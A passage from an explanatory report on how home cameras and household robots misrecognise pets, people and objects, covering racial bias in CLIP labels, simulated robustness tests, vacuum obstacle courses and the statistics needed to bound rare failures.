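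The help page is clearer about searching, which lets owners find events based on their descriptions. If a clip of a dog is described as showing a cat, a search for "dog" may well miss it. An owner who asks whether the dog got onto the sofa could then get a wrong answer even though the camera recorded it happening.

Mistakes about people are more serious. *SmartHome-Bench* (2025), an earlier test that compared models' descriptions of home videos with human-written ones, gives the example of a model that mislabels the homeowner as a suspicious stranger. A summary that repeated this error could report intruders on an ordinary evening.

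Google's main remedy for mislabelled pets is to give the model more information about the household. In June 2026 it introduced Pet Memory, which lets subscribers give Gemini a pet's name and type. Droid Life's *Gemini for Home Becomes Ultimate Pet Spy* (2026) quotes the company's claim that remembering these details will "reduce misidentifications", but gives no figures.

Pet Memory should help with the most common mistake. If a blurred picture favours "cat" by 2 to 1, but a dog is 50 times as likely as a cat in this house, a model that uses both facts would put the odds at 25 to 1 for the dog. However, it would also label a neighbour's cat in the same blurred picture as the dog, and probably give it the dog's name. Android Authority's *Google Home unleashes new personalized pet updates* (2026) raises the question of whether a dog in the kitchen is the owner's or a stray, the case where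 Pet Memory could mislead.

Sound is a newer source of evidence. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's descriptions can now include a bark, footsteps or breaking glass. A bark would have been useful in the family room with the supposed deer. But sound could also mislead a model that assumes it comes from whatever is in the picture. In the Wall Street Journal report, Kristi Buckley's dog barked at a cat outside her window, and the cat leapt into the air. Her Wyze camera's description called it a "ninja cat", but a model that also used the bark might have called the cat a dog.

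### People labelled as animals by race

Labelling a person as an animal can be a racial insult. In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a Black friend in an album called "Gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Wired found in 2018 that searching Google Photos for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey" returned nothing, and the New York Times found in 2023 that the app still couldn't find gorillas.

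Google eliminated false positives for "gorilla" by blocking the label, which also cut recall to zero. This matters little in a photo album, because few people need to search for gorillas. Blocking the label doesn't change the network's features, so a picture that would have received it gets a different label. The remedy also doesn't work as well for home cameras, which need the word "animal". If their makers block one word, a model that writes free text can use a similar one.

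Six years after the incident, OpenAI tested for the same kind of error in CLIP, a model that, like Perception Encoder, matches pictures with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports the test and calls it preliminary. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) describe the test most fully in *Evaluating CLIP*.

Researchers gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of mostly faces sorted into seven racial groups. CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels for each picture. Fourteen named a race and either men or women, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows the percentage of pictures in each group that CLIP gave a non-human or crime-related label.

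| Group in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Overall, 4.9% of the pictures got a non-human label. The rate for Black people was nearly twice that of the next group, and the margin of error was about two points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Adding the two columns shows that the groups differed more in which kind of offensive label they got than in how often they got one. CLIP gave an offensive label of either kind to 31% of pictures of Black people, 30% of White people and 32% of Indian people. But nearly half of those labels were non-human for Black people, compared with less than a fifth for White people.

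CLIP's errors also varied with age. It gave non-human labels to 14% of people aged 20 or under, and crime-related labels to about 18%. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and reran the test, the share of people aged 10 to 19 given either kind of offensive label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The closed label set is probably the reason, since all 14 human labels named men or women and none described a baby or a small boy. "Animal" may have matched a picture of a baby about as well as "Latino woman" did. A camera with only the labels "adult", "pet" and "vehicle" would have the same problem with the toddler behind the sofa, and its makers could fix much of it by adding a label for children. The new label in the study by Agarwal and colleagues didn't fix everything, as the rate for teenagers was still high at 14.7%.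 The study reports the label's effect by age but not by race, so we don't know how much of the gap for Black people it would have closed.

More training data hasn't reliably helped. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) repeated a version of the test on portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using the label "human being" and seven offensive labels. OpenAI's CLIP associated nearly 87% of the faces with the offensive labels, mostly "suspicious person". A similar model trained on 400 million public captioned pictures labelled 18.6% of the faces "human being", but this fell to 9.4% when the training set grew to 2 billion. With the same increase, the average score for "criminal" on Black women's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.45.

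These figures may look worse than those from 2021 partly because of the wording of the labels. Hardly anyone captions a portrait "human being", so the phrase is a poor match for almost any photograph of a person, whereas captions do describe people as suspects. Wording is less likely to explain the rise with more data, because the labels stayed the same. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of 14 such models, in which the same increase in data made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to give Latino men that label. In some smaller models, the probability fell.

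CLIP is old, but other systems still use its image encoder. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that LLaVA and another model, BLIP, use it unchanged and train only the language part around it. It is unclear whether the cameras now on sale mislabel people of some races or ages more than others. Google, Ring and Wyze don't appear to have published error rates by group. OpenHome can't answer the question either, because its guidelines rule out answers that depend on a person's demographic attributes, and it doesn't break down its scores by race or age.

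## Testing with image sets and simulated rooms

A fair test of how darkness affects a home camera's labels needs the same dog in the same position, once with the lamp on and once with it off. Comparing a night clip of an opossum with a daytime clip of a dog doesn't show the effect of darkness, because the animal has changed as well as the light. Pets and toddlers rarely hold still long enough for matched shots, so researchers edit photographs or simulate the room on a computer.

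Such tests measure robustness, which is how much of its performance a system keeps when one named factor changes. If $A_0$ is the accuracy in ordinary conditions and $A_{f,s}$ is the accuracy after factor $f$ has changed by an amount $s$, the loss is

$$\Delta_{f,s} = A_0 - A_{f,s}$$

and a robust system has a small loss. Average accuracy is a different thing. Suppose network A labels 90% of objects correctly in good light and 45% in dim light, while network B manages 80% and 76%. On a test set with 5% dim pictures, A scores about 88% and B about 80%. In a living room where half the pictures are dim, A would score about 68% and B 78%.

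Testers have to name the factor they are varying, because a system can cope well with dim light and badly with blur. ObjectNet varied the room, rotation and viewpoint together, which made it hard to tell how much each one mattered. Starting accuracy matters too, because a network that gets only 5% of its labels right can't lose more than 5 percentage points, so it will look robust whichever factor is tested.

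### Altering photographs

The simplest method is to take a labelled photograph, blur it or darken it, and run the system on both versions. The correct labels don't change, so nobody has to label the pictures again. A well-known set of such alterations, Common Corruptions, applies the same blur across the whole picture. Real motion blur depends on distance. If a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels moves sideways by $m$ while it takes a picture, a point at distance $d$ smears across

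$$b = \frac{F\,m}{d}$$

pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a movement of 2 mm, a sock 30 cm away smears across 4 pixels and a sofa 3 metres away across only 0.4. A uniform blur would therefore be too kind to the sock or too harsh on the sofa.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) describes 20 ways to alter images, most of which account for the scene's shape. To add motion blur, the program uses the distance of each pixel to turn the photograph into a cloud of points. It then moves an imaginary camera through the cloud, fills in the gaps that appear behind objects and blends the resulting views. A separate neural network can estimate the distances, so the method also works on ordinary photographs.

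The low-light alteration darkens the picture and then adds random speckle like that from a camera sensor. The speckle matters because a program can easily brighten a picture that is merely dark. If a pixel catches $N$ photons on average, the actual number varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Cutting the light to a quarter doubles the relative error, and brightening the picture afterwards brightens the speckle too.

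The team applied 14 of the alterations at five strengths to 16,000 indoor pictures, which gives about 1.1 million altered ones. Most of their tests measured how well networks estimate distances and the tilt of surfaces, which isn't recognition. When they altered ImageNet pictures, though, classifiers also did much worse, including some that their designers had trained to withstand altered images. They scored each classifier with the usual formula for such tests,

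$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{E_c}{E_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_c$ is its error rate under alteration $c$, $C$ is the number of alterations and the old network AlexNet serves as a yardstick. This isn't quite a measure of robustness. It never compares a classifier with its own results on clean pictures, so a classifier that is more accurate everywhere gets a better score even if it loses just as many points.

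Kar and colleagues also tested occlusion in scanned rooms by moving the camera until, for example, a plant covered part of a fridge. The better of two models outlined the fridge with about the same accuracy until half of it was hidden, but its outline of a couch got worse fairly steadily as more of it was hidden. A tester therefore can't use one limit for how much of an object may be hidden, and would need to measure the effect of occlusion separately for a cat and a toddler.

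### One factor at a time

A tester can turn a cat round in a rendered scene, whereas an edited photograph still shows the cat in its original pose. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for such tests. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and surroundings, and chooses which settings may change, such as the object's position, the background or the zoom. The program renders the combinations, runs the vision system on each picture and records which settings led to mistakes.

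The test used ResNet-18 and 16 household objects. One object, a coffee mug, appeared in 408 different surroundings. The network recognised it best in scenes labelled sky, field or mountain, and worst in those labelled indoor, city or building. This is the opposite of what we would expect from context alone, since mugs are usually indoors. The 

backgrounds where the network did well were mostly plain, while those where it did badly had many edges, so in this test clutter apparently hurt recognition more than a familiar setting helped it.

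Replacing an object's surface with animal skin had a larger effect. Among pictures that the network had labelled correctly, a covering of leopard, zebra or cow skin cut accuracy by 90% to 95%, and the new label usually matched the skin better than the shape. The network is old and small, but the test is relevant to homes, where a toddler might wear leopard-print pyjamas.

Changing one factor at a time can miss mistakes that occur only when two factors change together. The network generally recognised an orange well at double zoom, but failed at that zoom when the orange was in front of one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because four factors with four settings each give 256 combinations. A reasonable compromise is to test each factor individually, then add a few combinations that are common in real homes, such as dim light with a half-hidden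 child.

### Adding or removing one object

An insertion test measures whether a new object disturbs the labels of the things around it. The tester records every label in a picture, adds one object that doesn't cover anything important, runs the system again and matches the old boxes to the new ones. One possible score is

$$S = \frac{\text{other objects that keep their label}}{\text{other objects labelled before}}$$

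The study that pasted an elephant into a living room worked much like this, and LENS did the reverse by painting objects out. A renderer avoids the weaknesses of both because it adds or leaves out the object before drawing the picture, so the light and shadows fit and there is no painted patch.

Leclerc and colleagues ran something close to an insertion test by filling the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. They used only viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug. The network's label stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of those viewpoints. The network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and other mixtures made labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle" more likely.

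Some vision-language models answer differently when given the same picture twice, so before measuring $S$ the tester should repeat the run without changing anything. If 4% of labels change between identical runs and 10% change after someone adds crumpled paper, the paper accounts for only about 6 percentage points. The tester should also count changes from right to wrong separately, because a system that labels everything "clothes" gets a perfect $S$.

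### RoboCasa-Shift

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the one-factor method to a robot with an arm in simulated kitchens. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on four tasks: washing lettuce, rinsing a sink, putting a pan in to soak and stacking bowls in a cabinet. These were the only tasks from a list of 16 in which the robot succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 in ordinary conditions. The team left two other models out of the main test because they succeeded only 1 and 2 times in 40 attempts, so their performance could hardly get worse.

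The four shifts, each with three levels, were dimmer light, a turned camera, a robot that started out of place and a blurred picture. The team rendered examples to check that the levels were valid and in the right order, and settled on them without looking at how the robot performed, because it would otherwise have been easy to keep adjusting a shift until it gave a striking result.

The robot attempted each task from 20 starting situations, in ordinary conditions and under all 12 shifts, for a total of 1,040 runs. The objects, the instruction and the model's random numbers stayed the same across all runs from the same situation. The robot succeeded in 73.8% of runs in ordinary conditions. The table shows its success rate under each shift.

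| Shift | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80%, 60% and 40% of normal | 72.5% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| Camera turned by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Start typically off by 2, 5 and 10 cm, and by 2, 5 and 10 degrees | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blur with a spread of 1, 2 and 4 pixels | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Blur caused by far the most failures. It alters only the picture, so these failures began with perception, although the results can't show whether the robot mistook a pan for something else or misjudged where it was. A wrong starting position also changes what the arm has to do, so those failures may not come from perception alone. The levels can't be compared between rows because degrees of camera rotation and pixels of blur have no common scale.

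The robot did slightly better with the camera turned by up to 10 degrees than by up to 6. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger shift doesn't always do more harm, but the difference is only four runs in 80 and may well be due to chance. The result for light is also less reassuring than it looks, because they describe dimming the simulator's lamps but don't mention adding the speckle that a real camera produces in a dim room.

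Because the runs come in pairs, they also show what an average hides. If $N_{SF}$ runs go from success to failure under a shift and $N_{FS}$ go the other way, the fall in the success rate over $N$ pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{N_{SF} - N_{FS}}{N}$$

With the mildest camera turn, four of the 80 runs changed from success to failure and four changed from failure to success, so the success rate stayed at 73.8%. At the lowest light level, 18 outcomes changed, but the rate fell by only 2.5 points. Small differences can build up over a long task, so a changed outcome may mean only that the robot was already close to failing. But an owner will notice if the robot fails at a job it used to manage, even if it now succeeds at another.

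The team also recorded how far the robot got before it failed. The medium camera turn and the mild blur each cut the success rate by 18.8 points. Of the 21 runs that failed because of the camera turn, 4 (19%) ended before the first step of the task, compared with 8 of the 22 (36%) that failed because of the mild blur. With so few runs, the difference is only suggestive. The severe blur clearly caused early failures, since all 59 of the runs it ruined ended before the first step.

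### Perfect eyesight in a simulator

A simulator stores the position and name of everything in the room, so a tester can give a robot perfect recognition and see which problems remain. Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *HomeRobot*, did this with a wheeled robot that had to find a named object, pick it up, and put it down on another piece of furniture. They tested it in simulated homes, both with perfect labels and outlines from the simulator and with Detic, a detector that can look for almost any named object. They also tested it with Detic in a real three-room flat. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed each stage using skills learned by trial and error in the simulator.

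| Setting | Found the object | Picked it up | Found the destination | Put it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated homes, perfect labels | 66.6 | 61.1 | 50.9 | 14.8 |
| Simulated homes, Detic | 21.7 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Real flat, Detic | 70 | 45 | 30 | 20 |

Perfect labels tripled the share of objects the robot found, so recognition was a major bottleneck. Even with perfect labels, the robot failed in 85% of attempts, mostly because it had trouble moving through tight rooms and placing things. A version that used hand-written rules for moving and placing finished 5.1% of its attempts with perfect labels, 0.4% with Detic and 15% in the real flat.

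Surprisingly, the robot did much better in the real flat than in simulation with the same detector, so a simulated score can evidently be too low as well as too high. The simulation should have been easier in one respect, because it didn't model the gripper and gave the robot an object once it was close enough. But the flat had only eight kinds of object, including cups, bowls and stuffed toys, while the simulator used 129 kinds spread over many homes. Detic was also trained on photographs, so it may have recognised rendered images less well. Yenamandra and colleagues made only 20 attempts with each version in the flat, so the 15% and 20% success rates there differ by a single success.

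### General models in simulated homes

Detic is several years old, and many robots now use general vision-language models instead. In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested such models on pictures from two simulators, ALFRED and the more realistic LangR. In one test the models named the objects in a picture, and in another they drew a box round the object that a task required. The table gives the percentage of correct names and the average percentage overlap (IoU) between the model's box and the correct one.

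| Model | Names, ALFRED | Overlap, ALFRED | Names, LangR | Overlap, LangR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 60.8 | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 24.3 | 35.1 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.7 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 8.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained further on the same simulator | 75.8 | 81.7 | 86.5 | 93.2 |

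GPT-5's overlap of 24% measures how closely its boxes matched the objects' positions and sizes, not the share of objects it found. A box of exactly the right size that sits about 60% of its width to one side has an overlap of about 24%. That would be useless for guiding a gripper, but it would still show an owner roughly where the cat was. Claude's overlap of almost zero probably reflects how it writes coordinates more than what it can see, since it correctly named over a third of the objects in ALFRED.

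These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better here, as they did on OpenHome's clips.

The last row of the table shows that a small model overtook all the large ones after further training, but some of what it learned was particular to the simulator. When Bang and colleagues trained it on ALFRED and tested it on LangR, a different set of rendered rooms, it drew boxes more accurately, with overlap rising from 8.6% to 58.4%, but its score for names slipped from 29.0% to 26.8%. A real living room differs from either simulator at least as much as the simulators differ from each other.

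A more encouraging result comes from a robot in real rooms. Lilja, Hübel and colleagues (2026), in *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping*, trained a small vision-language model, SceneLM, to keep a written list of the objects in a place. For each new picture, the model can add an object to the list, correct an entry or delete one. It ran on board a four-legged robot and updated the list every half metre. In a laboratory full of deliberately arranged objects, the final list included 35 of the 44 things on the researchers' inventory. Most of those it missed were small or thin. Objects that didn't exist at all were rare, both there and in two other places, though the team gives no count. (In another passage, they give the same 35 out of 44 for all three places together.)

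SceneLM's training also included a test similar to an insertion test. The researchers put errors into some entries on a list and counted how many of the correct entries the model changed while repairing the list. Ordinary vision-language models changed 52% to 91% of the correct entries, while versions of SceneLM changed 10% to 25%. Further training can therefore teach a model to leave more correct labels unchanged.

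Its remaining mistakes would matter in a home. In one recorded scene it listed sheets of paper as napkins, a mistake that could put a drawing in the bin. In a cluttered office it often listed the same object twice, and outdoors it tended to list people again after they had moved. It might therefore count a toddler who crawled across a room as two children, though that would be safer than missing the child.

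### A test plan for the living-room floor

A tester could apply these methods to the running scene by rendering 200 versions of it, each with a toddler, a cat, a sock, a ball of crumpled paper and a child's drawing. The versions should use many different rooms, children and cats, because 200 pictures of one grey cat mostly test whether the system recognises that cat. The camera sits 8 cm above the floor. The levels below are only suggestions, but the tester should choose the levels before running any system.

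| Factor | Baseline | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with matching camera speckle | Full | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Blur of objects 30 cm away | None | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Hidden share of the toddler and the cat | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Extra objects on the floor | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The extra objects must not cover the toddler or the cat, because that would change hiding as well as clutter. The baseline and the 12 changes make 13 conditions. A fourteenth should combine the medium levels of hiding and clutter with the mild level of dim light, to match the room on an ordinary evening. For an insertion test, the tester renders each baseline scene twice more, once without the crumpled paper and once with a second drawing. Each scene therefore has 16 pictures, for a total of 3,200.

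Counting every mistake equally would make a missed sock as serious as a missed child. A weighted loss avoids this. If $m_k$ is the share of objects of kind $k$ that the system misses or mislabels, $w_k$ is the cost of one such mistake, $f$ is the average number of false reports of a person per picture and $v$ is the cost of each, then

$$L = \sum_k w_k\, m_k + v f$$

The table applies this to two invented systems.

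| | Cost of each | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler missed | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cat missed | 30 | 5% | 5% |
| Drawing missed | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Crumpled paper missed | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Sock missed | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| False reports of a person, per picture | 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **6.3** | **12.2** |

A's weighted loss is about half of B's, even though its unweighted average miss rate across the five kinds of object is 21%, three times B's 7%. The score also penalizes false reports, so a system can't improve it by reporting people who aren't there.

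The ranking depends on the weights, and people will disagree about them. If a missed toddler had a weight below about 26, B would rank first. A tester should publish the separate miss rates next to the total so readers can apply their own weights. For a robot with an arm, the weight should also depend on which wrong label the system gives the toddler.

Robustness is then measured by the rise in $L$ from the baseline to each changed condition, and the worst condition deserves as much attention as the average. With 200 scenes, a toddler recall of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to detect the large effects of blur or hiding but not to measure rare mistakes. A 2% miss rate means four missed toddlers in 200 scenes, and another 200 scenes could easily give two or seven. Rendering 2,000 scenes takes little more than computer time, provided the tester has enough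 different 3D models of children.

### Real mess and real animals

Simulated rooms contain no real mess or animals, which is an obvious objection to testing with them. Yenamandra and colleagues used homes that people had designed on a computer, with objects placed on stable surfaces within the robot's reach. A real laundry pile has overlapping sleeves, and a cat can flatten itself into it. Fur, cloth and crumpled paper, which make up most of what lies on the living-room floor, are hard to model well.

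The best evidence on the other side comes from Leclerc and colleagues, who rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room. For each object they chose five scenes that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly in simulation and five that it had got wrong, then arranged the real object to match and photographed it. The network was right or wrong in both versions 85% of the time. Because half of the chosen scenes were failures, a simulation with no connection to reality would have agreed 50% of the time. If $a$ is the accuracy on the real photographs,

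$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,(1 - a) = 0.5$$

whatever $a$ is. So 85% is a good result, but the objects were things like bowls, mugs and sandals. Agreement was lower for metal ones such as a hammer and a drill, whose shine is difficult to reproduce. Nobody should assume that it would be as high for a sleeping cat.

Kar and colleagues offer weaker support. They compared their refocused pictures with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program, and found that a network's errors on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.80). Both sets started from computer-generated scenes, so the comparison shows that their method matches After Effects but doesn't show that either matches a camera.

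A simulation can be somewhat unrealistic and still be useful for comparing two conditions. If the simulated cat's fur looks slightly wrong, it looks wrong with the lamp on and with it off, so part of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Some error remains, because dim light may hide the bad fur and make darkness seem less harmful than it is. Absolute scores don't benefit from this cancellation, as HomeRobot's results showed.

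Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a system fails to detect a simulated toddler whenever half of her is behind the sofa, its makers have found a specific problem to check in physical trials without putting a child in front of a robot. They learn much less if it detects her every time, because she does only what the designers thought to include, which may not cover throwing a blanket over her head. Testers who want real fur and laundry can photograph untidy floors from ankle height and add blur and speckle to the pictures, but they can't move the cat around in a photograph as they could in a simulation.

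## Testing in real rooms, and how many trials it takes

A physical test puts a real robot on a real floor, so nobody has to model fur, cloth or the light from a window. Trials are slow, though. A computer can render thousands of scenes overnight, but in a real room someone has to lay out every sock by hand, watch the robot and put the socks back before the next run.

Robot vacuum reviewers mostly use furnished rooms and obstacle courses. CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation, puts chairs and a bench in its test room to make it look like a home, and its testers comment on whether the robot hits things (CHOICE, *Vacuum cleaners*). RTINGS has a furnished room with a full-length mirror, which can confuse robots that navigate by laser (Jakab, 2025, *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog*). Its testers score robots subjectively in that room (*Our Robot Vacuum Tests*) and use a separate course for small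 hazards.

Reviewers test and score obstacle avoidance in different ways. Reviewed's *Here's how we test robot vacuums* lists simulated animal waste, table legs and raised carpet. Vacuum Wars runs five obstacle tests with each robot's avoidance set to maximum sensitivity, so owners who keep the default setting may get worse results. TechGearLab uses two sizes of simulated pet waste and gives points for avoiding it, but also considers how close to the mess the robot cleans. That distance matters because a robot can avoid everything by staying well away from it.

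Researchers who want more variety have to test in other people's homes, as Liu and colleagues did in ten. They lose some control, since a worse result in the next home could be due to the rug, the lamp or the dog. A reasonable compromise is to carry one set of objects from home to home, lay them out by the same rule each time and leave the rest of the room as it is. The robot also encounters the owner's clutter, which the tester can score separately.

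### The RTINGS obstacle course

Lanctot (2025), in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests Obstacle Avoidance*, describes the course in enough detail for someone else to build it. Carpet covers half the room, and the robot starts from a dock at the centre of the far wall. The obstacles are in the same places for every robot.

| Bare floor | Carpet |
|---|---|
| Pair of shoes | Pair of shoes |
| Sock, lying flat | Sock, lying flat |
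| Extension cord, loosely coiled | USB cord and charger, loosely coiled |
| Fake pet waste | Fake pet waste |
| Stainless steel pet bowl | |

The tester films three cleaning runs and records whether the robot avoided each obstacle and whether anyone had to step in. If the robot gets stuck, the tester gives it a chance to free itself before stepping in. With pet waste, even the lightest touch counts as an intervention, and the tester removes the pile at once. Avoiding obstacles makes up 48% of the score, and running without interventions makes up another 48%. The last 4% is a bonus for never touching the waste.

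iRobot's Roomba j7+ is the model the company launched with its pet-waste promise, and the j9+ is a later version of it. *iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba j9+* gives their results.

| | j7+ | j9+ |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided, bare floor | 93% | 67% |
| Interventions, bare floor | 0% | 0% |
| Avoided, carpet | 58% | 58% |
| Interventions, carpet | 0% | 8% |
| Always avoided pet waste | Yes | No |
| Score out of 10 | 9.2 | 8.1 |

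Lanctot writes that the score comes from the worst of the three runs, whereas Jakab writes that testers combine all three. The percentages in the table almost certainly combine all three, because one run past five obstacles can only produce a multiple of 20%. Three runs make 15 encounters, and 14 out of 15 is 93% while 10 out of 15 is 67%. The carpet test has 12 encounters, so 58% means that each robot avoided seven.

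These counts make the difference between the robots look much less certain. If the two were equally good on bare floor, chance alone would split their six failures at least this unevenly about 17% of the time. The pet-waste result is based on even less evidence, since each robot met only six piles. The j9+ needed one intervention in the whole test, and any touch counts as an intervention, so exactly one touch of waste separates its "no" from the j7+'s "yes". Even with a true failure rate of 39%, the j7+ would avoid all six piles one time in twenty.

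RTINGS's written descriptions of the robots don't always match its numbers. *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021), which the site has since updated, calls the drop in performance on carpet slight, though the avoidance rate fell from 93% to 58%. Jakab warns that some review text may not match the new results. According to *iRobot Roomba j9+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2024), the j9+ spots shoes and waste on bare floor fairly consistently but often bumps into cords and socks.

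### What the course leaves out

The course measures contact, not recognition, so it can't show how often either Roomba gives things the wrong name.

The score also has no penalty for excess caution. The j7+ stays so far from many obstacles that it leaves some floor uncleaned. In a different RTINGS test, the j9+ treated printed labels taped to the floor as obstacles and cleaned only a small part of the test area. Deleting its map fixed the problem.

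Fixed positions make the comparison between robots fair, but they test only one arrangement. Each object has its own spot, so no sock lies half under a shoe and nothing is buried in laundry. Because the method is public, a maker could also copy the course and adjust its robot until it passed. Testers could instead move the objects to new random positions for each run and use the same positions for every robot. This would keep the comparison fair and make such tuning harder.

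The course contains no people or animals, real or imitation. This is its largest omission as a test for living-room floors, because a robot with a perfect score might still run into a cat's tail.

### Stand-ins for people and pets

Testers use imitations when the real thing would be too unpleasant or dangerous to use. Fake pet waste is fairly easy to make because it only has to look real on camera and doesn't move. An imitation toddler or cat is much harder, and which properties it has to copy depends on the robot's sensors. A mannequin at room temperature is almost useless for testing a thermal camera, and a hollow one may slide away without triggering a bumper that a real child would have triggered.

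A less obvious problem with soft toys is that a more accurate vision system can fail the test. Suppose a tester leaves a plush cat on the rug to represent a real one. A system that can tell toys from animals will label it "toy", and a robot that tidies toys may try to pick it up. That would count as a failure even though the label was right, while a cruder system that calls anything with ears and fur a cat would pass.

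One way round this is to test recognition and movement separately. To test recognition, the tester pushes the robot past real cats and toddlers with its motors off, or carries its camera past them at the same height, and checks the labels afterwards. A parent can be in the room, and nothing drives at the child. To test movement, the tester turns recognition off, lets the robot drive at a dummy of the right size, weight and softness, and counts how often it makes contact. If the system fails to recognise a share $m$ of real cats, and the robot hits a share $c$ of the dummies when it doesn't know what they are, then the expected share of encounters that end in a collision is roughly

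$$P(\text{hit}) \approx m \times c$$

With $m$ at 2% and $c$ at 30%, the product is 0.6%. The true figure is probably higher, because multiplying the averages assumes the two failures are independent, and they tend to happen together. A cat lying flat under a towel, for example, is hard for the camera to recognise and for a depth sensor to detect. The tester should repeat the movement test with the dummy in the poses and places where recognition failed most often.

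The labels from real cats also help check the dummy. If the system recognises real cats in 90 of 100 passes but the dummy in only 60, later tests that use the dummy with recognition switched on will make the robot look worse than it is.

Adults can agree to lie on a floor while a slow, light robot approaches, much as the volunteers did in the fallen-person studies. But a small adult curled up on a rug is a poor substitute for a toddler, whose head is much larger relative to the body.

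### What a clean record shows

Serious mistakes should be rare, so a typical test of them ends with no failures at all. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

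$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is good once $n$ is above about 30.

By this rule, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. A robot vacuum that meets a pet or a child ten times a day has 3,650 encounters a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 36 failures a year. Showing that the robot fails no more than once a year would take nearly 11,000 clean trials. At two minutes each, that is about nine weeks of full-time work.

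The same arithmetic applies to product reviews. Vacuum Wars (2025) reports that Roborock's Saros 10R was the first robot to get a perfect score, 24 out of 24, in its five obstacle tests. If each point is one obstacle avoided, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The score is good evidence that the Saros 10R avoids obstacles better than a robot that hits half of them, but it hardly helps to determine whether the Saros 10R fails once a week or once a year.

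A test that allows no failures will also reject some good robots. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. It is better to count the failures and report the corresponding upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 1.6% for one failure in 300 trials.

Repeating the test until the robot passes is worse. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its maker runs the full test after each of ten software updates that change nothing important, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%, and the maker could truthfully advertise that pass. A record with no failures is convincing only if the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand and published every attempt.

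Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. If a vacuum passes the same sleeping cat five times in a cleaning run, that is arguably one trial, because the cat looked much the same each time.

### Why more homes matter more than more trials

Trials in one home resemble each other in the same way. They share the dog, the rug and the lamp, so if the robot mistakes this black dog for a cushion on this dark rug, it will probably do so again tomorrow. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-home correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. With $k$ homes and $m$ trials in each, the data are worth roughly

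$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 20 homes with 50 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 divided by 10.8, or about 93. A clean record then gives an upper bound of about 3%, ten times the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

The table shows what happens when the tester spreads the same 1,000 trials over more homes.

| Homes | Trials in each | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if none fail |
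|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 20 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 357 | 0.8% |
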